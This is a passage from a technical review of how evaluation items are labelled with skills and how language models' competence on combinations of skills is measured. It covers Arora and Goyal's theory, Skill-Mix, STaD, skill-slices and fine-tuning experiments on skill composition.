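The most reliable way to know which skills an item involves is to generate the item from chosen skills. In the digit task, a program picks the operations and a random string and then computes the answer, so the skills are known. For example, one item asks for the digits of 4165 to be sorted and then each increased by 1, which gives 2567. Berthon and colleagues generated 100,000 training items for each new skill this way, and could decide exactly which combinations to leave out.

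The method also works outside digit strings. *When Skills Fail to Compose* includes a set of skills that edit short records, for example by putting a person's surname first, doubling a total or rounding it down to a multiple of 10. Even here, a rule for building items guarantees only that an item names the skill, not that answering it requires the skill. If the total is 40, rounding it down changes nothing, so a model that skips the rounding still answers correctly.

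A larger limitation is that someone must be able to write the skill as a program. This is easy for sorting but hard for most of what people do when they read, argue or explain. For skills that are hard to program, researchers usually start from existing questions and try to work out which skills each one involves.

### Labels from models and experts

Berthon and colleagues suggest having a strong language model label each question with the skills it needs, then keeping the questions that need the target skill. They trace the idea to Didolkar and colleagues, who in 2024 had language models describe the skills behind mathematics problems in order to improve models' performance. A label accurate enough for that purpose may not be accurate enough for a test, because a worked example that involves roughly the right skill may still help a model, but a test item that doesn't require the skill distorts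 the score.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied model labelling to 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They took a list of skills from cognitive science, such as working memory and planning, and used ChatGPT 3.5 to mark the skills each question required, for up to 100 questions per set. The result is a table of ones and zeros much like a Q-matrix. But each entry is one model's estimate of what a question requires, and a language model may be able to answer from memory a question that people solve by planning.

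Experts can supply labels instead. Berthon and colleagues point to banks of school exercises, programming benchmarks and reasoning tests whose makers have already sorted each item into several categories. These labels are free to reuse, but their makers chose them for their own purposes. A label such as "fractions" may describe the topic of a lesson, the method a pupil should practise or a step that every solution requires. Labelling new collections is expensive, especially for difficult questions, because fewer people are qualified to label them. Different collections also use different labels, which makes their items hard to pool.

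Having experts write new items for a chosen skill is safer because they can design each item so that the obvious shortcuts fail. Kuang and colleagues' accounting and finance test was built this way. However, writing items by hand keeps such datasets small.

### Skills read off written solutions

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, labelled about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of which combine images and text. They had GPT-4o write out a solution to each question, using one skill per step and naming it after the step, rather than list the skills directly. GPT-4o gave each skill several names, from general to specific. Reading a treble clef, for instance, also counted as symbol identification, visual recognition and perception. They then grouped all questions that shared a skill into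 a "skill-slice". They found 278 slices with at least 100 questions each, and pooling the benchmarks gave them 51% more slices than using each benchmark separately.

The models differed much more on some slices than in overall accuracy. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on questions that involved computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate on questions that involved applying constitutional law. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are useful for illustrating the method, not as a guide to current models.

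To check the labels, Moayeri and colleagues asked three other models to mark which skills in a list were relevant to a question. Each list mixed the skills GPT-4o had given for the question with an equal number drawn at random from unrelated questions. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels and rejected most of the random ones. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people found 95.7% relevant and agreed with the models in 92.8% of cases. The labels were about as good for questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o misreads two notes on a musical staff but lists the right skills for reading them.

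This is good evidence that the skills are relevant, but a skill can be relevant to a question without being necessary for it, as repeated addition is for summing the numbers from 1 to 100. The random skills were also easy to reject because the researchers had chosen them to be unlike the listed skills. The check also could not detect skills missing from the list.

The 18% gap also can't be attributed to molar mass alone. A chemistry question that involves computing a molar mass usually involves other chemistry, and a model that is weak in the rest will do badly on the whole slice. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to get around it by turning single steps into questions, such as "What are the notes?", for 60 skills. They asked each question five times, reasoning that a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. Models contradicted themselves more often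 on skills whose slices had low accuracy (correlation −0.675). This supports using the slices as a rough guide, although a model can also give the same wrong answer five times.

### Skills read off mistakes

A solution written by one model may not show how another model solves the same problem, so two later methods look at what the tested model gets wrong.

*SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) labels the answers instead of the questions. A critic model compares two models' answers to a request and writes a critique, with help from small programs that check things like word counts. Another step breaks the critique into single judgments, for example that a model failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe when planning a family trip. An algorithm then builds a tree by grouping judgments about similar tasks and merging similar groups into larger ones. A researcher can cut the tree near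 the top to get broad skills such as coding, or lower down to get narrow ones such as writing database queries. A model's score on a skill is the share of favourable judgments in that group.

This gives credit and blame separately for each part of an answer, whereas Arora and Goyal count a failed item against every skill it requires. However, the score is not a success rate on a fixed set of items. A skill enters the tree only when the critic comments on it, and two models can be judged on different tasks. The researchers had to add a procedure to match one model's groups with another's.

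The researchers checked the grouping more carefully than the judgments. People rated how similar pairs of tasks were, and after the researchers removed the doubtful cases, the algorithm correctly put together 91.6% of the similar pairs and separated 88.3% of the dissimilar ones. In this check, they assumed that the critiques were reliable. When a second critic model judged 1,000 pairs of answers, its verdicts correlated at 0.65 with the first critic's, which leaves considerable room for disagreement about whether a model had succeeded.

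*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strict sense of "require". The name stands for scaffolded task design, and scaffolding is a term from education for temporary help given to a learner. A "teacher" model splits a problem into steps and solves each one. If the tested model fails the original problem, it gets new versions in which more and more of the steps are already solved.

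In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are to add 3 and 4, subtract the 7 from 16, and multiply the remaining 9 by 2, which gives $18. Suppose a model fails the original problem and still fails when told that she uses 7 eggs, but succeeds when told that 9 are left. The model can evidently do the multiplication but has difficulty doing the subtraction and multiplication together.

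The researchers tested whether the solved steps helped the models, or only the rewording that came with them. When they replaced the supplied numbers with placeholders, accuracy on problems the models had solved with help fell from 100% to about 12%, so at least one of the supplied answers mattered. But the help always starts with the first step and accumulates, so success after two solved steps does not show whether the second alone would have been enough. The split into steps is also only one of several possible, and the tested model might normally solve the problem another way.

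An and colleagues checked the splits in several ways. They kept a problem only if the teacher model reached the right answer in every version. Another model, given only the steps and their answers, could reconstruct the final answer in 88% to 99% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When a different teacher model split the problems in a benchmark on dates and times, an average of 3.7 of the five most common sticking points stayed the same.

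Discarding the problems that the teacher handles inconsistently may leave an easier set. In a collection of difficult mathematics problems, 773 of about 1,320 remained, and one of the tested models scored 46% on these compared with 37% on the full set. For the other two benchmarks, the difference was below 2.5 percentage points.

Splitting a problem can also produce poor test items. An and colleagues tested each step separately as a comparison, and six models scored between 11% and 29% on steps labelled as extracting numbers from text. The same models solved 78% to 94% of the word problems those steps came from. It is hard to solve a word problem without extracting its numbers, so the low scores can hardly measure that skill. A likely explanation is that a step such as finding how many eggs the ducks lay makes little sense without the story.

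### What wrong labels do

None of these methods produces perfect labels, so it matters how much error a dataset can tolerate. Berthon and colleagues tested this for training data. They trained skill tokens for inverted polarity, with adding 1 as the held-out skill. To simulate labelling errors, they replaced inverted polarity with another operation in some training items and changed the answers to match, but left the skill token in place.

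Accuracy on inverted polarity alone held up until about 40% of the labels were wrong. On items with two or three skills, it was already worse at 20%, especially when they included the held-out skill. A plausible reason is that even with 40% of the labels wrong, the token still most often stands for inverted polarity, which may be enough when an item requires no other skill. A researcher who tests only the single skill could therefore miss damage that combined items would reveal. However, the experiment covers only one skill and one held-out partner, and its errors were random. A labelling model is more likely to repeat the same mistake, for example by attaching "logical reasoning" to every question containing "if".

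Wrong labels in the test data have a different effect, which simple arithmetic can show. Let $q$ be the share of items that do not require the target skill despite their label, $r$ the model's success rate on those items, and $\tau$ its success rate on the rest. The measured score is then

$$(1-q)\,\tau + q\,r.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.60 and the mislabelled items are easy, with $r = 0.95$. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the score is 0.62, which is close enough for most purposes. If 30% are wrong, the score is 0.71, and a second model with $\tau = 0.90$ and the same $r$ would score 0.92, so the true difference of 0.30 between the models would shrink to 0.21. A relevance check like the one for skill-slices may find only 6% of labels wrong, but the share of items that a model could answer without the skill can be much larger. For shifting and sorting in both orders, that share is one half, even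 though every label is relevant.

### How finely to divide skills

Even with perfect labels, somebody has to decide what counts as one skill. Berthon and colleagues treat sorting in ascending and descending order as two skills. A model that can sort only in ascending order has a competence of 1 on the first skill and 0 on the second, but it would score 0.5 on a single "sorting" skill if half the items required each order.

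Some skills are also combinations of others. Sorting in descending order is the same as sorting in ascending order and then reversing. Inverted polarity, one of the two skills that Berthon and colleagues taught as new, is the same as adding 1 to each digit and then applying ordinary polarity. Adding 1 to each digit of 472 gives 583, and polarity turns that into 101, which is also the inverted polarity of 472. The base model already had both operations, so one could describe inverted polarity as a new name for a combination of them. Shifting can't be described this way, because no sequence of the base model's operations moves the last digit of every string to the front and leaves the rest in order.

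An and colleagues labelled the same problems with lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills. One problem gives the hours at which two people are free and asks how many half-hour meetings they could hold, with the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The labels, slightly shortened, were as follows:

| Step | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills | 40 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find when both are free | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Overlap of time intervals | Overlapping free time in several schedules |
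| Find the possible half-hour slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Slot counting | Counting feasible meeting slots |
| Count the slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Slot counting | Counting feasible meeting slots |
| Format the answer | JSON reporting | Scheduling slots | JSON output | Formatting results in JSON |

The list of five skills groups steps together even though a model could easily be good at some and bad at others. The list of ten mislabels formatting the answer as scheduling. The list of 40 adds little here except longer names. An and colleagues chose 20 skills for this benchmark but 40 for the school mathematics problems, where they found shorter lists too coarse. They based the choice on how many steps fitted no skill, how evenly the steps were spread over the list, how distinct the skills were and how specific they seemed. These criteria are sensible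 for making a tidy list, but meeting them does not show that a model learns or loses each skill as a unit.

Dividing skills finely also leaves few items per skill. Moayeri and colleagues collected solutions containing about 128,000 different skill names, each used about five times on average. Only a tiny fraction of those names had the 100 questions they wanted for a slice, so they had GPT-4o give broad names as well as narrow ones. Tian and colleagues' tree offers a similar choice, with more judgments but less detail nearer the top.

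Categories from psychology do not obviously solve the problem. Bhandari and colleagues used their table of cognitive skills to study which parts of Llama 2 and two related models mattered for which question sets, then grouped skills that relied on similar parts. The groups did not match the standard division into memory, executive function, language and social cognition. This could mean that abilities are organised differently in language models than in people. But the researchers linked skills to parts of the models only through whole question sets, so errors in ChatGPT's labels could also have hidden a real match.

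A better reason to accept a division into skills is that success on some items with a label predicts success on others with the same label. Moayeri and colleagues tested something like this by sending each question to whichever of their three models had done best on other questions labelled with the same skills. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using a single model for every question. The labels captured something that carries over to new questions, though part of it may be familiarity with a subject such as law rather than skill at a procedure. The division is easier to justify when a researcher teaches a model a new skill, because the training data determine what the model has had a chance to learn.

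## Competence on combinations of skills

A list of 10,000 skills contains about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion groups of four, so nobody could build a dataset for every combination. Arora and Goyal tried to infer how many combinations a model must have learned from its prediction loss alone. Later researchers drew combinations at random and tested models on them.

### From prediction loss to single skills

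The theory has two main assumptions. The first is that each text uses a random mix of $k$ skills, as in the definition of competence. The second is that the model's average loss on the test questions stays close to its excess loss (the part due to the model's shortcomings) on ordinary text, for example within a factor of 1.1. A text counts as failed if the loss on its questions is at least 1/2, so if the average loss is $\delta$, at most a fraction $2\delta$ of the texts can fail. For example, if the average loss is 0.025, at most 5% of texts can fail.

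If these failures were spread evenly, every skill would have an error rate of 5%. But a model might fail mainly on texts that require certain skills, and those skills would then have much higher error rates. Arora and Goyal have no theory of which texts a model gets wrong, so they allow the failures to fall anywhere. Their Theorem 8 limits how far the failures can concentrate on a few skills. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of texts that fail. Then at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$, provided that

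$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha \,\|\, \alpha) > \frac{H(\theta)}{k\theta}.$$

Here $H(\theta) = -\theta\ln\theta - (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\theta$. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which measures how far a proportion $p$ is from an expected proportion $q$. The paper writes the condition as one longer inequality, which is equivalent.

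Suppose a model fails on 5% of texts and every text requires eight skills. $H(0.05)$ is about 0.199 and $k\theta$ is 0.4, so the right side is about 0.496. A guarantee for 80% of the skills corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$. The left side reaches 0.496 when $\beta\alpha$ is about 0.66, so $\beta$ is about 3.3. At least 80% of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most about 16.5%.

The proof is a counting argument. If the weakest 20% of skills all had error rates above 16.5%, they would fill at least 66% of the skill slots in the failed texts, even though they fill only 20% of the slots in texts generally. With $N$ texts, the chance that a given set of failed texts is this lopsided is roughly $e^{-k\theta N\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and there are about $e^{N H(\theta)}$ ways to choose which texts fail. The expected number of lopsided sets is the product of these two quantities, which is practically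 zero when the condition holds. The number of ways to choose the weak skills hardly affects this result, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than texts.

A simpler argument gives part of the same result. If all skills are equally common, their average error rate is 5% regardless of which texts the model fails on. No more than 20% of skills can have error rates above 25%, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%. The theorem lowers this limit from 25% to 16.5%, but only because each text mixes several random skills. With two skills per text, the theorem would not improve on 25%. With four the limit would be about 21%, and with sixteen about 13%. Arora and Goyal infer that, at the same loss, models should learn skills more effectively from complex text than from simple text.

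### From single skills to pairs

To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal randomly join the texts two at a time and count a joined text as failed if either half fails. If 5% of the original texts fail, at most 10% of the joined texts fail. A joined text requires 16 skills, which form eight random pairs, so Theorem 8 applies again with pairs instead of skills and 10% instead of 5%.

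By Corollary 13, halving the loss gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Suppose the model fails on 10% of texts at first. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most about 31% for 80% of the skills. After the loss halves, the limit for single skills falls to 16.5%, and the 31% limit holds for 80% of pairs. If the loss halves again, that limit holds for 80% of groups of four.

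By one estimate, a model's excess loss roughly halves when its parameters and training data both increase tenfold. Competence on pairs of skills would then be one such increase behind competence on single skills, and competence on groups of four would be two behind. These are guaranteed minimums of competence, so a model could do better.

However, the close link between skills and pairs largely follows from the definition of competence. A failed text counts against every skill and every pair of skills it requires. If 5% of texts fail and all pairs are equally common, the average error rate over pairs is also 5%, so at least 80% of pairs must have error rates of at most 25%. This bound uses only the average, yet it is tighter than the corollary's 31%. A single skill is never tested alone, since each of its texts requires seven others, so it's not surprising that competence on pairs stays close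 to competence on single skills.

### Combinations that were not in the training data

Arora and Goyal also claim that a model must have learned combinations of skills that were not in its training data. In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model is already good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Increasing the training data tenfold three times, to 10 trillion tokens, halves the loss three times, so the larger model should be about as good at most groups of eight skills as the smaller one was at single skills. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ such groups. Even if each token began a new text with a different group of eight, the training data would include about one group in 250 trillion.

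If the assumptions hold, a model with low loss on new text must handle new combinations, because nearly all new text contains them. This would count against the "stochastic parrots" criticism that language models only repeat what was in their training data. The argument does not work for pairs of skills, since a corpus of that size could easily contain all 50 million.

It also depends on how evenly skills are used. The general version of the theorem lets some skills be more common than others, and the guarantee then covers most combinations when each is weighted by how often it occurs. If a few hundred skills account for most of what texts require, the most frequent combinations could all have been in the training data, and the model might have learned only those. Even if all skills are equally common, the guarantee leaves out a fifth of the combinations. For pairs, that is about 10 million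 combinations, and the model could fail on them every time.

### Objections to the assumptions

The skills that a real text requires are correlated. A legal judgment is likely to require several kinds of legal reasoning, and a poem several literary devices. Arora and Goyal's division of text into clusters partly allows for this, but skills are still mixed at random within a cluster, and their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in each cluster.

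Skills can also depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) simulates skills that a model begins to learn only after it has learned certain others. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) builds prerequisites into a theory of combinations. In its model, two skills can be combined if they occurred together often enough in training, or if a chain of such pairs links them. If the training texts often combine metaphor with irony and irony with syllogism, the model can also combine metaphor with syllogism. As the training data grow, these links join most skills into one network, and the ability to combine most pairs appears suddenly, whereas Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement. The linking rule is an assumption, though, and needs testing as much as the assumption of random mixes does.

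*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the random mixes of skills but describes the learning process. Its simplest learner can pick up a new skill only from a text in which it already knows all the other skills. Most of the learning happens suddenly, after about one training text per skill if texts average three skills each, or about 2.5 if they average five. Texts with more skills therefore slow this learner down, whereas they strengthen the guarantee in Arora and Goyal's theory. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal compare texts at the same loss, while Liao and colleagues ask how much text is needed. However, the results suggest different choices of training data.

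The second assumption, that loss on the test questions tracks the excess loss, is harder to check. Nobody can compute the excess loss from a corpus alone, since doing so requires knowing how predictable the text is to people. In support of the assumption, Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess loss at some word is $\epsilon$, there is a two-choice question that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, or about 14% for an excess loss of 0.01. But this question is artificial, because it asks which of two long lists contains the next word. The proof doesn't show that the model would do equally well on a question about who feared violence.

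The numbers in the worked example are also optimistic. The scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, which researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla, puts the loss at

$$1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, where 1.61 is the entropy of the text. With 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the excess is about 0.25 per token. If the average loss on test questions were the same, as many as half of the texts could fail, and the theorem's limit on the error rate of 80% of the skills would be above 100%. To reach the 0.025 of the example, the model would need more than three further tenfold increases in size and data. The constants apply to one design and training method, so this is only a rough check. It does suggest that the theorem is better at showing how competence could grow than at predicting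 the competence of a particular model.

Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only text from the distribution the model was trained on, so the theory gives no reason to expect success on kinds of text missing from the training data.

### Testing random combinations with Skill-Mix

As an illustration, Arora and Goyal asked a chatbot for a few lines of text that combined pronoun resolution, simple logic, simple physics and an understanding of sentiment. They and several colleagues turned this idea into a test called Skill-Mix (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). A model must display all of $k$ randomly drawn skills in a short text about a randomly drawn topic. Another language model grades the result.

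Yu and colleagues chose 101 skills with entries or listings in Wikipedia, so that every model's training data would cover them. The skills include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). The 100 topics are things people write about only occasionally, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model can revise its first answer. The final text may have at most $k-1$ sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence. When the researchers took the test themselves with $k=4$, they needed more than seven minutes per answer on average.

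In one example, the task was to combine modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor in two sentences about sewing. The answer compared needles to keys for composing melodies, then digressed to a bird that sounds like Mozart. The grader gave it the points for the metaphor and the red herring but not for modus ponens. The answer contained an "if … then" statement but drew no conclusion from it.

Arora and Goyal's competence is a model's success at answering questions about existing texts, whereas Skill-Mix tests whether the model can write a text combining several skills. The model is told which skills to use and can choose a situation in which they are easy to combine. The grader checks whether the text displays a skill, which is easier to establish than whether a question requires one.

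A model can still get credit for a skill that its text displays by accident, so Yu and colleagues left out skills that occur in almost any text. In a stricter version they also removed 17 skills that GPT-4 found in at least 5% of short passages from RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. Models have probably learned these common skills best, and combinations of them are the most likely to have occurred in training.

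### How Skill-Mix is scored

A text can earn up to $k+3$ points, one for each of the $k$ skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit. Yu and colleagues reported, among other scores, the share of combinations on which a model earned full marks and the average fraction of the skills it displayed. The fraction counts as zero for a text that misses any of the other three points.

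The two scores can differ widely. A model that always displays five of six skills would score 83% on the fraction but would never earn full marks. Full marks are closer to Arora and Goyal's competence on a group of skills, because one missing skill makes the whole text a failure. The fraction better shows how close the model came to displaying every skill.

GPT-4 was by far the best of the models they tested. Its results for five and six skills, with GPT-4 also as the grader, were:

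| Scoring | Full marks, k = 5 | Skills shown, k = 5 | Full marks, k = 6 | Skills shown, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 86% | 29% | 84% |
| No credit for a skill the text names | 24% | 82% | 19% | 80% |
| Same, without the 17 common skills | 12% | 79% | 8% | 76% |

The second row is there because models sometimes wrote things like "her self-serving bias was evident" instead of showing the bias. Under the original scoring, GPT-4 earned full marks on 68% of combinations of three skills, GPT-3.5-turbo on 20%, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 2%.

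These percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because the model wrote three texts for each combination and Yu and colleagues kept the best score. If the three attempts were independent, GPT-4's 36% at $k=5$ would correspond to a success rate of about 14% per attempt. The true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 36%, depending on how often more than one attempt at the same combination succeeded.

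The results fit the theory loosely. Among the three LLaMA-2 chat models, which had the same training data and methods, the larger ones generally did better at combining larger numbers of skills. But Falcon-180B-Chat, from another developer, did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat despite having more than twice as many parameters.

All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Berthon and colleagues used Skill-Mix in 2026 to test skill tokens, with GPT-5 as the grader, but their test model had only 3 billion parameters and they used only the ten skills that Yu and colleagues had made public. *SkillNet* (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found them weak at combining skills from large community collections. But a "skill" in that paper is a package of instructions for an AI agent, so a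 model may fail because it chose the wrong packages, not because it can't combine procedures.

### Were GPT-4's combinations new?

Yu and colleagues estimated how many of GPT-4's successful combinations could have been in its training data. Using the stricter list of skills, they found that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. They put the number of sentences in RedPajama at no more than 50 billion. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

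$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5\times10^{10}) \approx 0.07.$$

At most 7% of the combinations would then have occurred in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two fifths of its successes would be new. For six skills, the expected number is 0.001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so almost all its successes would be new. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour.

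The estimate for five skills is sensitive to the amount of training text. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues repeat the calculation for 2 trillion tokens in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) and get 11%, which is nearly as high as GPT-4's score. The result for six skills is much less sensitive, since even ten times as much training text would raise the expected number only to 0.01.

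The scores are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues used 100 combinations for each value of $k$. If they obtained the strictest scores by dropping every combination that contained a common skill, only about 39 would be left for $k=5$ and 32 for $k=6$. GPT-4's scores of 12% and 8% would then represent about five and three successes.

The assumption that skills occur independently is another weak point. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups would have taken too many resources. Literary devices tend to occur together, so a collection of speeches or poems might contain many more five-skill passages than the formula predicts.

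A more basic problem is that the formula counts a combination as new even if only the topic is new. Without the topic, the expected number of passages for a given group of five skills rises from 0.07 to as much as 31, and for a group of six it is about 0.45. These are upper limits, so the true numbers may be much lower, but the calculation can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen all its successful skill combinations applied to other topics. It supports the claim that GPT-4 wrote something new, but is much weaker evidence that it combined skills in a new way. Arora and Goyal's counting argument avoids this problem by assuming 10,000 skills, while Skill-Mix has 101.

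### Language models as graders

A simple program can check whether a string is sorted, but judging whether a sentence contains a red herring requires understanding the sentence, so Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as graders. Each graded every text three times, and a majority vote decided each point. The graders sometimes added up the points incorrectly, so a small program did the sums. LLaMA-2 once took "complex question", the name of a fallacy in which a question contains a hidden assumption, to mean a complicated question.

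Scores depended heavily on the grader. With three skills ($k=3$), LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 2% of combinations when GPT-4 graded and on 47% when it graded itself. It also favoured models from its own family. It gave full marks to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 33% of combinations and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from another company, on 17%, whereas GPT-4 never gave either model full marks. Yu and colleagues saw a smaller bias of this kind among the GPT models.

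Yu and colleagues compared the graders with people in a small test. Five researchers graded five texts, each worth seven points. Per point, GPT-4 differed from the mean human grade by 0.257 on average and LLaMA-2 by 0.268, while the standard deviation among the people was 0.261. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that both models were reasonable graders. But the two models gave very different scores elsewhere, so the test was evidently too small or too easy to distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one. Yu and colleagues preferred GPT-4 because of their own spot checks, which are better evidence, though less systematic.

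Newer graders still have this problem. Tessl, a software company that tests how much written instructions help coding agents, reports that using a single model as judge can shift results by more than seven points, depending on the model's family. Tessl averages the scores of three judges: Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Averaging reduces the influence of any one family but doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

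### Teaching models to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues, a group that again included Arora and Goyal, tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. GPT-4's lead over such models might suggest that this ability comes only with scale. They had GPT-4 write Skill-Mix answers and kept only those that earned full marks from GPT-4 as grader. This left 13,957 texts: 4,077 with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three.

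Zhao and colleagues divided the 101 skills by category, because a random division would have put closely related skills in both sets. The 53 training skills were literary and rhetorical, and the 48 held-out skills covered areas such as logic, common sense and understanding other people's minds. All the texts with two or three skills used only training skills. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested them on combinations of held-out skills with new topics.

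The table shows the share of three-skill combinations on which each model earned full marks. This time, models earned no credit for naming a skill in the text.

| Fine-tuning texts | LLaMA-2, held-out skills | LLaMA-2, training skills | Mistral, held-out skills | Mistral, training skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| One skill | 5% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| One or two skills | 25% | 12% | 37% | 26% |
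| One, two or three skills | 37% | 24% | 49% | 34% |

On held-out skills, which no fine-tuning text had combined, LLaMA-2 rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral from 8% to 49%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, rather than only particular combinations.

One complication is that, after fine-tuning, both models did better on held-out skills than on training skills (37% against 24% for LLaMA-2). Unfamiliarity can hardly make a combination easier, so the held-out skills must have been easier to combine, or the models must have known them better beforehand. The scores before fine-tuning support this, since LLaMA-2 scored 28% on held-out skills and 17% on training skills when combining two skills. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how much a model loses when a combination is new. Comparing each group's scores before and after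 fine-tuning is more informative, and both groups improved greatly.

The held-out skills were also not entirely new to the models. The single-skill texts used all 101 skills, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to be sure that the models knew each one. They call the held-out skills "previously unseen skills" in the abstract, but explain in a footnote that these were missing only from the texts that combined skills. The experiment therefore tests new combinations of practised skills, which is what a study of composition needs, but it does not show that training on metaphors prepares a model to use a logical form it has never practised.

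Fine-tuning on single-skill texts alone helps to separate these effects. It raised LLaMA-2's success with one held-out skill from 46% to 87%, but its success with three only from 4% to 5%. Nearly all of its later improvement must therefore have come from the texts that combined skills. For Mistral, the single-skill texts account for 12 of the 41 percentage points gained, so part of its improvement came from learning the individual skills or the test format better.

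The "meta-skill" may be narrower than its name suggests. A text with one skill is allowed one sentence, but a text with three is allowed only two, so a model must learn to fit several skills into a short text. GPT-4's answers show how to do this, and a model could use the same style for any list of skills. That would be real generalisation, but it might not help with a mathematics problem in which each step depends on the previous one. Zhao and colleagues note that their results may not extend beyond language skills.

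Fine-tuning also raised success rates on combinations of more skills than any single training text contained. On groups of four held-out skills, LLaMA-2 went from 1% to 9% and Mistral from 1% to 26%. On groups of five, LLaMA-2 reached 2% and Mistral 13%. Arora and Goyal's theory does not predict this, because it covers only groups no larger than the number of skills in a training text.

The choice of texts mattered as well as their number. On combinations drawn from all 101 skills, LLaMA-2 earned full marks on 17% of three-skill items after training on the roughly 10,000 texts with one or two skills. The share rose to 30% when it was trained instead on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills. This agrees with Arora and Goyal's expectation that skill-rich text teaches more. It does not support the slower learning expected from Liao and colleagues' simplest learner, but that learner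 starts with no skills, whereas LLaMA-2 had already learned many of them in pretraining.

### A second grader and a harder test

GPT-4 had written the training texts, selected them and graded the final answers, so the models could have learned to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly without getting better at combining skills. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, grade LLaMA-2's answers on combinations drawn from all the skills. With three skills, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 7% to 57% under Claude's grading and from 2% to 33% under GPT-4's. After fine-tuning, 29% of the combinations earned full marks from both graders, so Claude also passed most of the answers that GPT-4 passed.

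This is good evidence that the improvement was not just due to GPT-4 giving higher marks to answers in its own style. The size of the improvement remains uncertain, since one grader passed almost twice as many answers as the other. The check also did not include Mistral or measure held-out skills separately. The researchers inspected some answers themselves. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost. An increase from 4% to 37% is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but differences of a few percentage points could be.

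The results were less encouraging on a harder test. Zhao and colleagues added about 1,000 texts that each combined four skills to the training data, then tested the models on combinations of five skills, excluding common ones. Mistral earned full marks on 23% of combinations of training skills but only 2% of combinations of held-out skills, and LLaMA-2 on 16% and 5%. Without the four-skill texts, neither model had scored above 3% on either group. These percentages may be based on few test items, but both models learned from the added texts to combine five training skills, and little of that ability carried over to held-out skills.

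## Comparing competence on familiar and unfamiliar mixes

Zhao and colleagues compared whole groups of skills, and their held-out group happened to be the easier one, so their scores could not show how much worse a model does on a new mix. Berthon and colleagues studied one new skill at a time and asked whether it works as well with a partner skill left out of its training as with those included.

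### Two competence scores

Berthon and colleagues divide the skills that the base model has already mastered into two sets. $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ contains the partners that accompany the target skill $S$ in training, and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ contains the held-out skills. They then measure competence on $S$ twice. The first score, $\tau_S^{\text{ID}}$, is the success rate on familiar mixes, which combine $S$ with skills from $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$. The second, $\tau_S^{\text{OOD}}$, is the success rate on unfamiliar mixes, which include a held-out skill. If the model has learned $S$ in a general form, the two should be about equal:

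$$\tau_S^{\text{OOD}} \approx \tau_S^{\text{ID}}.$$

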